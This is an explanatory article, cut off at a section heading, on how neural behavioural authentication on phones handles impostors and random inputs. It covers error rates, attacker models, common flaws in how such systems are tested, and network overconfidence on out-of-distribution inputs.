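# How neural behavioural authentication on phones withstands impostors and random inputs

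## How does a phone recognise its user from behaviour, and who might try to pass as that user?

Behavioural authentication checks a claimed identity from how a person acts, such as how they swipe, type, walk or hold the phone. It is a form of biometrics, like fingerprint and face recognition, but it measures habits rather than body parts. A PIN or a face scan checks the user once, at unlocking, while behaviour can be measured in the background for as long as the phone is in use. Much of the research therefore aims at continuous authentication, which checks the user repeatedly during a session.

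Researchers have tried many behavioural signals. *Sensor-based Continuous Authentication of Smartphones' Users Using Behavioral Biometrics* (2020) surveyed more than 140 methods, of which 29 used touch gestures, 28 the phone's motion, 20 typing, 19 gait and 16 voice, while another 34 combined several signals. *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments* (Podapati, Nigam and Das, 2025) covered 41 studies of adaptive authentication, in which a phone tightens or relaxes its checks as the apparent risk changes. About 64% of these studies used machine learning and about 62% used continuous authentication. Older classifiers such as support vector machines and random forests were still common, but the use of neural networks was growing.

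Deployment lags behind research. Podapati and colleagues found that cloud processing still dominated and that few designs kept the computation on the phone. *A Review on Secure Authentication Mechanisms for Mobile Security* places continuous authentication on smartphones in the near future. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards body's rules for logging in to online services, treat it as optional. After login, a service may monitor typing cadence and other signs for possible fraud; if it suspects fraud, it should make the user log in again, end the session or alert support staff. Users' habits also change, and *Adaptability of current keystroke and mouse behavioral biometric systems*, a survey not confined to phones, concluded that current approaches cannot adapt to those changes.

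### From a swipe to a decision

Suppose someone scrolls through a page. Their finger lands near the bottom of the screen, at 540 pixels across and 1,600 down, travels for a quarter of a second, and lifts at 600 across and 700 down. The touchscreen records the finger's position and contact area every few milliseconds, so the raw data is a short table of times, coordinates and areas.

The software uses that table to compute a feature vector, the list of numbers that the classifier takes as input. The Android system described in *Continuous Smartphone Authentication via Multimodal Biometrics and Optimized Ensemble Learning* (2026) uses the start and end points, the distance, the velocity overall and along each axis, and the accumulated contact area. For this swipe, the distance is √(60² + 900²) ≈ 902 pixels, and the velocities are 60/0.25 = 240 pixels a second sideways and 900/0.25 = 3,600 pixels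 a second up the screen. A network trains poorly on numbers of such different sizes, so the software usually puts them on a common scale by subtracting each feature's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation, the typical spread around that average. If the training swipes average 800 pixels with a standard deviation of 150, the distance of 902 becomes (902 − 800)/150 = 0.68.

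The scaled vector (or, in some designs, the whole sequence of readings) then goes into a neural network, a stack of weighted sums and simple non-linear functions whose weights come from training. Here the network outputs a single score between 0 and 1, which measures how closely the swipe resembles the user's earlier swipes. Suppose the swipe scores 0.83. This is not quite an 83% chance that the right person is holding the phone, because the score doesn't account for how often strangers pick it up. Finally, the system compares the score with a threshold for that user. In the notation of *Behavioral Authentication for Security and Safety* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2023), it accepts a behaviour record *x* from user *k* when *g*(*x*) > *d*ₖ, where *g* is the model and *d*ₖ is the threshold. With a threshold of 0.60, the swipe passes.

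Other signals need different early processing, but the later steps stay much the same. For typing, the software measures durations. The software company inovex defines dwell time as the time a finger stays on a key and flight time as the gap between releasing one key and pressing the next. A password has the same keys in the same order every time, but free text varies, so it gives the software fewer matching key sequences to compare. For gait, the phone's accelerometer, which measures acceleration, records a roughly repeating wave that the software has to cut into strides or fixed windows before it can compute anything. Shoes, clothing, walking surface, speed and mood all alter the wave, and *Adversary Models for Mobile Device Authentication* (Mayrhofer, Mohan and Sigg, 2020) noted a lack of studies on how those changes affect security.

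Motion sensors work even when the finger is idle. The 2026 Android system splits acceleration into gravity, which gives the phone's angle, and the remainder, which comes from the hand. A gyroscope adds the speed of rotation. The system processes this motion data with a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors along a recording. For swipes and taps, it uses recurrent networks, which take readings in order and carry a memory from one to the next.

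A single swipe is weak evidence of who is using the phone, so a continuous system combines several samples. *Continuous Smartphone Authentication via Multimodal Biometrics and Optimized Ensemble Learning* compares three ways of combining its motion, swipe and tap scores: a vote, in which two of the three must exceed 0.5; a plain average; and a weighted average. If a signal is missing, as taps are while somebody watches a video, the weighted average rescales the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. For example, if motion has a weight of 0.5 and a score of 0.9, and swipes have a weight of 0.2 and a score of 0.4, the combined score is (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4)/0.7 ≈ 0.76.

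A system can pool over time in the same way, by voting on three swipes in a row. If each swipe by a stranger had an independent 10% chance of passing, a two-out-of-three vote would cut that to 2.8%. But the swipes are probably not independent, because a stranger whose swipes happen to resemble the user's is likely to keep swiping that way. Waiting for three swipes also gives the stranger more time with the phone. If the result is doubtful, the system can fall back on a stronger check. In *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026), the system checks the rhythm of a typed password at login, monitors free typing afterwards, and returns the user to the password if the rhythm drifts suspiciously.

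### Binary, one-class and metric-learning models

A binary model trains on samples from the genuine user, labelled 1, and samples from other people, labelled 0. For each sample, the training program compares the network's output *p* with the label and computes a loss, typically −log *p* for the user's samples and −log(1 − *p*) for everybody else's. A confident mistake therefore produces a much larger loss than an uncertain output. For a stranger's swipe, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.3, while an output of 0.5 gives only 0.69. The program adjusts the weights a little to reduce the loss, and repeats this many thousands of times. This produces a boundary between the user and those particular other people. The phone then accepts a new sample if *p* exceeds the threshold. The loss does not directly constrain the network's output for inputs that resemble neither group.

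A one-class model trains only on the genuine user's samples, so the developer needs no data from strangers. A common neural version is the autoencoder, which compresses each feature vector of, say, 30 numbers to 5 and then rebuilds the 30 from those 5. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and the copy. Since 5 numbers can't carry everything, the network learns to reproduce the regularities in this user's behaviour, and the developer hopes it will reproduce other behaviour badly. The phone accepts a new sample if the rebuilding error is below a limit. A developer might set the limit so that 95% of the user's own held-back samples pass, but can't tell from the training data how many strangers would also pass, because it contains none.

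A metric-learning model trains on many people, and the eventual user need not be among them. The network turns each sample into a point, and training moves one person's points together and different people's apart. One widely used method takes samples in threes: an anchor *a*, another sample *s* from the same person, and a sample *o* from someone else. The loss is max(0, *D*(*a*, *s*) − *D*(*a*, *o*) + *m*), where *D* is distance, and it falls to zero once *o* is farther from *a* than *s* is by at least a margin *m*. Halim, Chekole and Zhou (2026), in *LABBA*, apply a loss of this type to an unusual signal, the sound of somebody blowing at the phone's microphone. Their network turns each recording into 128 numbers, and the system compares these with the numbers for the user's stored recordings using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two points lie in the same direction from the origin and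 0 when the directions are at right angles. Most systems would apply a threshold to the similarity, but Halim and colleagues pass the comparison, together with one based on the timing of the blows, to a small language model for the final decision. Metric learning is attractive in practice because a new user can enrol by supplying a few samples for storage, without anyone retraining the network.

### False acceptances and false rejections

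Whichever model produces the score, the system can accept an impostor or reject the genuine user. An impostor here is anyone else whose input is submitted as the genuine user's. The false acceptance rate (FAR), which some papers call the false positive rate, is the share of impostor samples that the system accepts. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of the genuine user's samples that it rejects.

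For example, ten swipes from the genuine user might score 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81, 0.77, 0.71, 0.66, 0.52 and 0.41, and ten from impostors might score 0.74, 0.69, 0.58, 0.47, 0.44, 0.31, 0.24, 0.18, 0.11 and 0.05. The system accepts any swipe that scores above the threshold.

| Threshold | Genuine swipes rejected | FRR | Impostor swipes accepted | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 5 of 10 | 50% |
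| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.70 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also rejects the owner more often, and lowering it does the reverse. At a threshold of 0.60, both error rates are 20%, and this shared value is the equal error rate (EER). Papers often report the EER because it summarises the trade-off in one number that doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. But a phone has to run at a particular threshold, which may not be the one where the two rates are equal. The free-typing monitor in *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication*, an ensemble of four networks, has an EER of 10.05%. At a threshold that holds the FAR to 5%, it accepts 83.53% of genuine samples, so the FRR is about 16.5%.

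The rule for picking the threshold also matters. The 2026 Android system searches for the threshold and weights with the best F1 score, which is 2*A*/(2*A* + *B* + *C*) for *A* genuine samples accepted, *B* impostor samples accepted and *C* genuine samples rejected. On the twenty scores above, F1 peaks at a threshold of 0.50, which lets through three impostor swipes in ten. A test with many more impostor samples would favour a higher threshold. Accuracy is an even worse guide than F1. If fifteen people contribute equally and one of them is the genuine user, a system that rejects every sample is right 14 times in 15, or 93% of the time, but never accepts the genuine user. The Android system had fifteen participants and reached a peak accuracy of 99.23%, but the FAR and FRR can't be calculated from that figure alone.

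### What an attacker knows and can reach

An FAR also depends on who supplied the impostor samples. Mayrhofer and colleagues grade attackers by capability and effort. Capability ranges from an ordinary user, through a developer who knows the system's internals, to an insider with its cryptographic keys. Effort ranges from one individual's resources to a state's. For behavioural authentication, it also helps to ask where the attacker's input enters the pipeline.

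The weakest attacker is the zero-effort impostor, who behaves as usual without trying to imitate the phone's owner. This might be a curious colleague or a stranger who finds the phone on a train. Such an attacker needs only physical access to the phone. Most published error rates are for this kind of attacker.

An imitator knows more about the user, having watched or filmed them, and tries to swipe, type or walk as they do, perhaps after practising. Mayrhofer and colleagues class casual imitation, usually by students or colleagues of the researchers, as minimal effort, and place professional actors trained to copy body movements in a higher class. In both cases, the input still passes through the sensors and is limited to what a human body can do.

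Someone who can submit data directly to the classifier escapes that limit. Malicious software on the phone might do this, as might a doctored app that sends data to a remote server for checking. This attacker can replay a recording of the user, invent raw sensor readings, or, if the interface allows it, invent the feature vector itself. Invented raw readings still go through feature extraction, so the resulting distance and velocity are consistent with each other, while an invented feature vector can combine values that no finger could produce. Software can also make attempts far faster than a person, unless the system limits them.

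The remaining attacker has a copy of the model or a collection of other people's behaviour. With the model, they can work out in private which inputs score well and submit only those. With population data, such as a public typing database, they can start from the most common rhythms and hope that the user's is among them, without ever having seen the user. In both cases, the attacker still needs either direct access to the classifier or a human or robotic finger that can perform the chosen input on the phone.

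Research has concentrated on the bottom of this range. Mayrhofer and colleagues found that most work on biometric authentication for mobile devices showed only that a method could tell a small number of people apart, without considering an attack scenario. Five years later, Dehling, Kawelke and Lo Iacono (2025) similarly judged in *SoK: Continuous Authentication Beyond Error Rates* that researchers had not sufficiently investigated attacker models and deployment scenarios.

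### Two tests with the name "random attack"

Papers use "random" in two senses. In some, the experimenter picks another participant at random and presents that person's ordinary swipes as the user's, which is the zero-effort test under a different name. In others, a program draws every entry of the feature vector uniformly from its permitted range and submits the result, with no person involved. The classification by Mayrhofer and colleagues doesn't separate the two, since its zero-effort class includes both the curious colleague and untargeted brute force.

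A classifier can do well on one of the two tests and badly on the other. Suppose there are only two features, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so that every possible input is a point in a square. Real people's swipes, including the user's, are spread evenly over a patch 0.2 wide and 0.2 high in one corner. One classifier accepts a tiny spot around the user's swipes and also, because no training sample fell there, the entire far half of the square. It accepts no other person's swipes, so its FAR is close to zero, but it accepts a uniformly random point more than half the time. Another classifier accepts only a 0.1 by 0.1 box inside the patch. It accepts a random point 1% of the time, but because the box covers a quarter of the patch, it also accepts about a quarter of other people's swipes.

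The FAR depends on where people's behaviour lies in the feature space, while the success rate of random numbers depends on the volume of the acceptance region, the part of that space that the classifier accepts. A claim that a system withstands 99% of "random attacks" could describe either test. If it meant random numbers, it would be true of the second classifier above, even though that classifier accepts one in four swipes from strangers.

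## Does a low reported error rate mean that another person will be rejected?

A low reported error rate does not by itself mean that another person will be rejected. It describes how a system did against particular impostors, phones and time periods, and researchers often choose all of these in ways that make strangers easier to reject than they would be in use. The most thorough measurements of this come from touch authentication. *FETA* (Georgiev, Eberz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 studies of swipes and scrolls, found six common flaws in how researchers had tested their systems, and then collected enough data to measure how most of them affect the EER.

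Their data came from 515 people, 470 of whom took part remotely on nine models of iPhone. These participants scrolled through a mock social media feed and swiped through a picture gallery once a day for either 7 or 31 days, although many dropped out early and the average was 13 sessions. The other 45 came to a laboratory and did similar tasks on three Android phones. For each user, the researchers trained a binary model on that user's swipes and an equal number from other people. Their main classifier was a support vector machine, which isn't a neural network, but they repeated the central comparisons with a small neural network with three hidden layers. All the impostors were zero-effort, meaning that they didn't try to imitate the user.

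The table lists the three flaws that most exaggerated the systems' performance. The last two columns show how much each flaw lowered the EER, in percentage points.

| Flaw in the test | Earlier studies with the flaw | Support vector machine | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's swipes in the training data | 80% | 2.55 | 3.41 |
| Several phone models mixed together | 28% | 4.08 | 2.40 |
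| Training swipes drawn at random from the whole period | 18%, and unclear in another 30% | 2.27 | 2.06 |
| All three together | – | 8.89 | 8.99 |

The combined test of the support vector machine used samples of 40 users, the median in the earlier studies. The EER was 4.9% with the flaws and 13.8% without them. So the same kind of classifier, on swipes from the same data collection, would accept about one in 20 strangers' swipes according to the flawed test and about one in 7 according to the corrected one.

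### Impostors the classifier has already met

A binary model needs other people's samples for its negative class, and the researcher needs impostors to test it. The obvious source for both is the rest of the study's participants. Although nobody tests on the same swipes that they trained on, the classifier has still trained on other swipes by each of the test impostors. A stranger who picks up the phone would not have supplied any.

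Suppose a classifier uses only two features, swipe speed and contact area, on a common scale. The user swipes fast (1.0) and has a fairly large contact area (0.5). Most of the other participants swipe slowly (about −0.5) and have the same contact area as the user. The impostor is almost as fast as the user (0.9) but has a small contact area (−0.6).

First, the researcher puts some of the impostor's swipes into the negative class. Speed alone no longer separates the two classes, so training pushes the network to use contact area as well. The network might compute *z* = 3 × speed + 3 × area − 2.5 and convert *z* to a score, 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). For a new swipe by the impostor, *z* is 2.7 − 1.8 − 2.5 = −1.6, and the score is 0.17. At a threshold of 0.60, the phone rejects the swipe.

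Now the researcher leaves the impostor out of the training data. Speed alone separates the user from everybody who remains, so the network can tell them apart without using contact area. It might learn *z* = 4 × speed − 2. The same impostor swipe then gives *z* = 1.6 and a score of 0.83, and the phone accepts it.

| Swipe | Speed | Contact area | Score with the impostor in training | Score with the impostor left out |
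|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine user | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Typical other participant | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Impostor | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The network that accepts the impostor performs slightly better on the typical participant than the one that rejects the impostor, so testing on the training population would not reveal the weakness.

Eberz and colleagues identified this problem in *Evaluating Behavioral Biometrics for Continuous Authentication* (2017). According to Georgiev and colleagues, that paper showed that including the attacker in the training data artificially lowers the success rate of zero-effort attacks. Georgiev and colleagues later measured how the effect depends on the number of participants. In a study of 11 people, each attacker supplies 10% of the negative training data, and in a study of more than 101 people, less than 1%. Depending on the sample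 size, including the attacker lowered the support vector machine's EER by between 0.3 and 6.9 points, with the biggest reductions in the smallest samples. When the attackers are in the training data, the EER therefore rises as the study grows, even though more data would normally lower it.

Georgiev and colleagues randomly split everyone except the user into two groups, trained on one and attacked with the other, so none of the attackers appeared in the training data. The attackers still used the same app for the same tasks, so this test is probably easier for the system than a cross-dataset test.

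### The person or the phone?

In many studies, each participant uses their own phone, so each label in the data identifies both a person and a phone. A network that learns to distinguish the phones will therefore appear to distinguish the people.

Phones differ in shape, screen resolution, how often the touchscreen takes a reading, and the range of values their pressure and area sensors produce. Suppose the user's phone records the finger's position 60 times a second and everybody else's records it 120 times a second. A network that takes raw readings could reject every impostor using only the time between readings, and its FAR in the study would be 0%. If a thief then picked up the user's phone, the readings would still come 60 times a second, and the network would accept every swipe. Training does not penalise this, because the loss depends only on whether the output matches the label.

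Georgiev and colleagues checked whether swipes carry information about the phone. They trained a support vector machine to identify the iPhone model from a single swipe and tested it on people who were not in its training data. It was right 44% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among the nine models. Among the three models with the same screen size, resolution and pixel density, it was right 49% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The identification is far from perfect, but an authentication system can combine even a weak clue about the phone with weak clues about the person.

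They also compared the EER for the users of each iPhone model with the EER for an equally large group drawn from all nine models. On iPhone 8s alone, for instance, the EER was 12.4%, and in a mixed group of the same size it was 8.8%. The mixed group had the lower EER for all nine models, although for three of them the difference was not statistically significant. The results for individual models show reductions of 2.5 to 4.5 points. (The paper's abstract gives 3.2 to 5.8, which doesn't match them.)

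An older result supports this but is harder to interpret. *Touchalytics* (2012), a study of touchscreen authentication with non-neural classifiers, reported error rates that were on average 2% higher when all the users shared one phone than when they used several. But different instructors had run the sessions on different phones, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the device or the instructor had helped the classifier.

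Restricting a study to one phone model removes much of the problem but may not remove all of it, since two phones of the same model can differ slightly, for example in the calibration of their motion sensors. The most direct test is to have somebody else use the victim's actual phone.

In *BehavePassDB*, Stragapede, Vera-Rodriguez and colleagues (2022) warned that nobody could know whether the leading classifiers distinguished users or devices, and they collected data to address this. Participants installed an app on their own phones and did everyday tasks (typing, reading, swiping through a gallery and tapping) in separate sessions, while the app recorded the touchscreen and background sensors. The database has 51 users for development, 10 for validation and 20 for evaluation. Each phone in the validation and evaluation groups has four sessions by its owner and two by a different person.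 Stragapede and colleagues tested a metric-learning model on the database. It used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, and combined the scores from the different sensors.

This design still doesn't isolate the effect of the phone. *IJCB 2022 Mobile Behavioral Biometrics Competition (MobileB2C)* (2022), which reports on a contest with the same four tasks, distinguishes "random" impostors, who are other people on other phones, from "skilled" impostors, who use the victim's phone and try to imitate the victim. If a system accepts more of the skilled impostors, the cause might be the shared phone, the imitation, or both. Separating the two effects would take a third group who use the victim's phone without imitating the victim.

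Lahrech, Bennis and colleagues, in *Targeted Semi-White-Box Backdoor Attacks in Behavioural Biometric Authentication Systems* (2026), trained an LSTM and a convolutional network on 51 BehavePassDB users as a baseline for an attack on the training data. Before that attack, with impostors who made no effort to imitate the user, the LSTM accepted 16% of other people's typing, 18% of their reading, 26% of their gallery swiping and 33% of their tapping. It accepted between 66% and 84% of the genuine user's samples, depending on the task. The convolutional network accepted the same share of other people's tapping and slightly more of their data from the other three tasks. Since the participants used their own phones, the impostors' data presumably came from different phones than the user's. If so, the networks accepted a sixth to a third of the impostor samples even though differences between phones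 could have helped to identify them, and they could do worse against somebody holding the victim's phone.

### Testing on the past

A phone records its user for a while, then trains a model, then authenticates. A study that collects all its data before training can ignore this order. Some researchers pool each user's swipes, train on a random portion and test on the rest, so many of the test swipes are older than some of the training swipes.

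The flaw matters because swipes from one sitting are alike. If somebody did the seventh session lying on a sofa, a random split puts some sofa swipes into training and others into the test, and the classifier has only to match them. In use, it would meet the sofa with no warning. Georgiev and colleagues compared several ways of dividing the data from the 409 people who had completed at least two sessions, using the support vector machine:

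| Training data | EER |
|---|---|
| First half of one session, tested on the second half | 5.6% |
| Random swipes from all sessions | 6.4% |
| The user's earliest swipes, tested on the later ones | 8.6% |
| Whole sessions, tested on later whole sessions | 10.1% |
| Whole sessions picked at random, tested on the others | 10.2% |

The last two rows are nearly identical, although only one keeps the sessions in chronological order. In this data, keeping each session entirely on one side of the split therefore mattered much more than training on the past and testing on the future. The 8.6% result illustrates the same point, because the cut between the earliest and later swipes can fall in the middle of a session.

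Accuracy could still fall over time. The comparison didn't fix the interval between training and testing, and a phone might go for months without enrolling its user again. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026) varied this interval directly in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, using data from 85 people who typed the same 40 passwords, four times each, once a week for eight weeks. A template here is the stored summary of a user's enrolment samples, and template ageing is the loss of accuracy as those samples get older. The data almost certainly come from computers rather than phones, since the participants switched from university to personal computing equipment in week 5, when a national COVID-19 lockdown began. The numbers therefore can't be applied to typing on a touchscreen, although the method could.

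The researchers trained on about 51 people at a time and tested on about 17 others, who supplied both the genuine users and the impostors. All the impostors were therefore unseen. Two of the four systems were metric-learning networks, one an LSTM and the other a transformer, which compares all parts of a sequence with one another instead of reading them in order. Their EERs rose with every additional week between enrolment and test:

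| Weeks between enrolment and test | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 27.2% | 29.0% | 32.1% | 34.0% | 37.1% |
| Transformer | 14.6% | 18.4% | 21.4% | 23.4% | 25.5% |

The two systems that weren't neural networks aged in much the same way. More than a third of the transformer's seven-week increase in error rate came in the first week, so a study that enrols and tests people in the same week misses much of the effect. The error rates are high even at week 0, and Parkinson and colleagues suggest that 85 people are far too few for networks whose original versions trained on thousands. They found it hard to say which system ages fastest. The only difference that held up when they repeated the whole experiment and changed the statistical model was that the LSTM aged more slowly than a simple distance-based matcher, and they suspect this is because the LSTM had less accuracy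 to lose.

These EERs come from thresholds recalibrated for each interval, so they measure how well the system could still separate users from impostors. With a fixed threshold, ageing would probably show first as false rejections, because the user's typing has drifted from the template while strangers' typing is no closer to it. If the provider then lowers the threshold to reduce false rejections, more impostors pass. If the system updates the template with recently accepted samples, it may enrol an impostor who got through.

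Practice alone doesn't explain such changes. *Data behind mobile behavioural biometrics* (Eglitis, 2020) described research on learned movement sequences in which early samples made recognition worse and behaviour kept changing after recognition had levelled off. Georgiev and colleagues looked for a practice effect in the swipes of the 68 people who had completed all 31 sessions, and found no significant difference between early and late sessions. But these people had presumably been swiping for years before the study, whereas a new password has to be learned.

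### Small samples, pooled swipes and missing code

The median study in the review by Georgiev and colleagues had 40 users. With unseen impostors, a sample of that size made the system look slightly worse than it was. The support vector machine had an EER of 9.14% with 40 users and 8.41% with 400, because a classifier that trains on more strangers learns more about how strangers swipe. The neural network's EER differed by 0.87 percentage points between the two sample sizes.

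The more serious problem with a small sample is that it may, by chance, include nobody who is easy to impersonate. If 2% of people were very easy to impersonate, a study of 40 would have a 45% probability (0.98⁴⁰) of including none of them. A study of 400 would almost certainly include some. Recording the same people for longer does not make up for a small sample. Among those 68 participants, Georgiev and colleagues found no trend in the EER as the number of sessions grew.

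Training also introduces chance, because a network starts from random weights and sees its data in a random order. Parkinson and colleagues trained each of their networks three times on identical data. For one group of test participants, the LSTM's EER was 29.7%, 35.2% and 29.6%. A researcher who trained it only once could have reported any of these, and the difference between them is larger than the effect of any single flaw in the FETA table. The transformer's EER varied less for the same people, at 20.6%, 20.8% and 21.5%. Parkinson and colleagues attribute 58% of the LSTM's variance between test groups to this randomness, but that figure is a ratio of standard deviations, and the share of the variance would be about a third.

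Pooling several swipes into one decision can reduce errors. For the support vector machine, averaging the scores of two consecutive swipes cut the EER from 8.2% to 5.9%, and averaging twelve brought it below 3%. The flaw is reporting only the pooled figure, as 17% of the studies did, because readers then can't compare a system that pools ten swipes with one that pools two. Pooled figures also apply only when every swipe in the window comes from the same person. When a thief takes over an unlocked phone, most of the swipes in the window are still the owner's. If the owner's swipes average 0.8 and the thief's average 0.3, then after the thief's third swipe a ten-swipe window averages (7 × 0.8 + 3 × 0.3)/10 = 0.65. If the phone locks when the average falls to 0.60, it doesn't lock until the fourth. Georgiev and colleagues tested such mixed windows and found the system severely insecure during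 an intruder's first few swipes. In their data, twenty swipes took 14 seconds, which is long enough to open a message.

Withholding code or data has no measurable effect on the EER, but it makes the other flaws harder to find. Only 8 of the 30 studies had shared their data, and two of the links to it no longer worked. None of the 30 had published its complete code. In 30% of the studies, the reviewers couldn't work out how the researchers had divided the swipes between training and testing.

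### Errors that fall on a few people

Suppose that all these flaws are absent and a system has an average FAR of 8%. With ten users, each could have a FAR of 8%, or nine could have a FAR of 2% and one a FAR of 62%, since (9 × 2 + 62)/10 = 8. In the second case, the tenth user has little protection, and neither that user nor the provider could tell from the published average.

The same thing can happen among the impostors. A user's FAR of 8% could mean that every stranger passes on 8% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, a stranger would then pass ten checks in a row about once in a hundred billion tries, and continuous authentication would work very well. Alternatively, 8% of strangers might pass every time while the rest never pass. Further checking would then achieve nothing, and those 8% could use the phone all day. Eberz and colleagues (2017) criticised the EER on similar grounds,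 arguing that it doesn't adequately describe systematic errors.

Georgiev and colleagues found that EER varied widely between users. The average was 8.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.57 percentage points and a tail of users who did much worse. A user one standard deviation above the average would have an EER of about 14%. The spread narrowed as the researchers added users, by more than the fall in the average could explain. This makes it harder to compare studies by the spread of their errors, because a study of 40 people will tend to find more bad cases than a larger study of the same system. Still, the FAR of the worst-protected users, or a plot with one point per user, provides information that an average can't. How easily someone can be impersonated depends partly on the shape and size of their acceptance region.

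The individual EERs slightly understate the error to expect in use, because the researcher picks the threshold from the test scores, while a phone has to fix its threshold in advance. When Georgiev and colleagues chose the threshold from the training data, the average error rose from 8.7% to 10.2%.

Georgiev and colleagues also cite *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems* (2019), by Sugrim and colleagues, for the argument that the EER can mislead when a system has particular requirements for false or correct acceptances. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve is a fuller alternative that plots the share of genuine samples accepted against the share of impostor samples accepted at every threshold.

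In the keystroke study by Parkinson and colleagues, the system with the lower EER did worse at a strict threshold. Averaged over all the intervals, the transformer had an EER of 21.2%, and gradient boosting, a non-neural method that combines many small decision trees, had an EER of 23.2%. With thresholds strict enough to let in only 1% of impostor samples, the transformer rejected 86.4% of genuine samples and gradient boosting rejected 79.7%. Neither would be usable at that setting, and an operator who needed a FAR of 1% could not have learned this, or which system did better, from the EERs.

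### Recent practice, and some defences of it

A few papers from 2026 give an idea of current practice, but they are too few to show whether the field has improved. Samples remain small. The Android system that combines motion, swipes and taps had 15 participants, and Lahrech and colleagues used 51. *BioMoTouch* (2026), which identifies people from how they press the screen and how the phone moves as they press, collected 400 thumb presses from each of 38 people, who sat still and held the phone with both hands. It separates the 15 people who trained the feature extractor from the 23 who enrolled as users, which is better than testing on the people used for training. However, its negative samples come from all 38 people, and its stated safeguard is that they don't overlap with the positive samples, which is weaker than requiring every impostor to be unseen.

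The keystroke study avoids more of the problems. Parkinson and colleagues used unseen impostors, controlled the time since enrolment, trained their networks several times and published their code and data. But their 85 participants came from a single institution.

Researchers who include attackers in the training data can reasonably reply that some providers do hold data from many users. *Smartphone Impostor Detection with Built-in Sensors and Deep Learning* (2020) describes "impostor detection-as-a-service", in which a provider trains each model on data from the user and from potential attackers. (It counts detecting an impostor as a positive, so a false positive means rejecting the genuine user, the reverse of the usual meaning in this field.) A later paper, *Smartphone Impostor Detection with Behavioral Data Privacy and Minimalist Hardware Support* (2021), assumes that many people would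 refuse to send their sensor data to a central service, and considers training both with and without other users' data.

Even where such a service exists, the reply applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because an attacker may be one of the provider's customers without being in the negative class of the victim's model. If the provider has a million customers and trains each model against a thousand of them, a randomly chosen customer has a 0.1% chance of being in any given model's negative class, so testing with unseen impostors is still right. If the provider used every customer, each attacker would supply a tiny share of the training data, and the FETA results suggest that including them would make little difference. The reply works best for a small closed group, such as a company that enrols all its staff and mainly fears that they will use one another's phones. Training on the likely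 attackers is a defence in that case, but the resulting FAR applies only to colleagues, not to thieves from outside the company.

Mixing phone models is easier to defend. Georgiev and colleagues make an exception for remote authentication, where an attacker can send data from any device. If a bank's server checks behaviour during a login, recognising the phone helps to keep out an attacker who is using a different one. It still matters how much of the accuracy comes from the phone, because the bank could check the device in simpler ways, and that part of the accuracy disappears when the attacker has stolen the customer's phone.

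Random splits are the hardest to justify, since no phone can train on swipes that its user hasn't made yet. These flaws matter even when a study only compares classifiers on the same data, because they lower the error of some classifiers more than others. Including the attacker's data lowered the EER by 3.96 points for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which judges a swipe by the most similar swipes in its training data, but by only 2.55 points for the support vector machine. A nearest-neighbour classifier that was actually one point worse than the support vector machine could therefore score better in such a test.

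## How do networks treat people and recordings unlike anything in their training data?

A network can classify an input with high confidence even when it resembles nothing in the training data, and will sometimes accept it as the owner's. One-class and metric-learning models are less prone to this because they measure how close an input is to the owner's behaviour. In published tests, they reject almost every recording taken from other datasets. But those recordings usually differ from the owner's in phone, activity and place as well as person, and some of these models also reject the owner when recording conditions change.

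### High confidence far from the data

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from a different source or situation than the training data. Many networks handle such inputs badly because they are built from ReLU units, each of which computes a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or 0 if it isn't. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network computes an affine function, which is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that these networks almost always give high-confidence predictions far from their training data.

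A network with one feature and two units shows why. Let the feature be swipe speed *s* on the common scale, with every training swipe between −2 and 2, and let the network compute *z* = 6 × max(0, *s* − 0.5) − 4 × max(0, *s* − 1.5) − 2. The score is again 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A typical swipe by the owner, at *s* = 1, gives *z* = 1 and a score of 0.73. At every speed above 1.5, both units are active, so *z* = 2*s* + 1. At *s* = 10, faster than any finger could move, *z* is 21 and the score is within a billionth of 1.

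*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) describes how networks generally behave far from their training data. If an input *x* is multiplied by a growing factor *t*, the network eventually computes a single affine function, *tVx* + *a*, where *V* and *a* stay constant as *t* grows. With one output, the score then approaches 1 if *Vx* is positive and 0 if it is negative. Confident rejection does no harm, but ordinary training does not determine which directions lead to acceptance.

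Limiting the inputs helps only partly. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that confidence can't grow without limit if the inputs are bounded, but in the example, capping the speed at 2 still leaves a score of 0.993. Hein and colleagues therefore proposed training the network to give low confidence on inputs away from the data. Covering that space would take very many samples, so their method searches near each sample for the input that gets the highest confidence and trains on that. The 2023 paper instead adds an extra output class and proves that this class dominates the original ones far from the data. A phone could treat the extra class as a rejection.

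Neither remedy is meant to stop a stranger who picks up the phone and swipes normally. The network in the previous section that ignored contact area accepted such a stranger, whose swipe speed of 0.9 was well inside the normal range. An authentication system has to reject both this stranger and the absurd input at *s* = 10, for different reasons.

### Training on the owner alone

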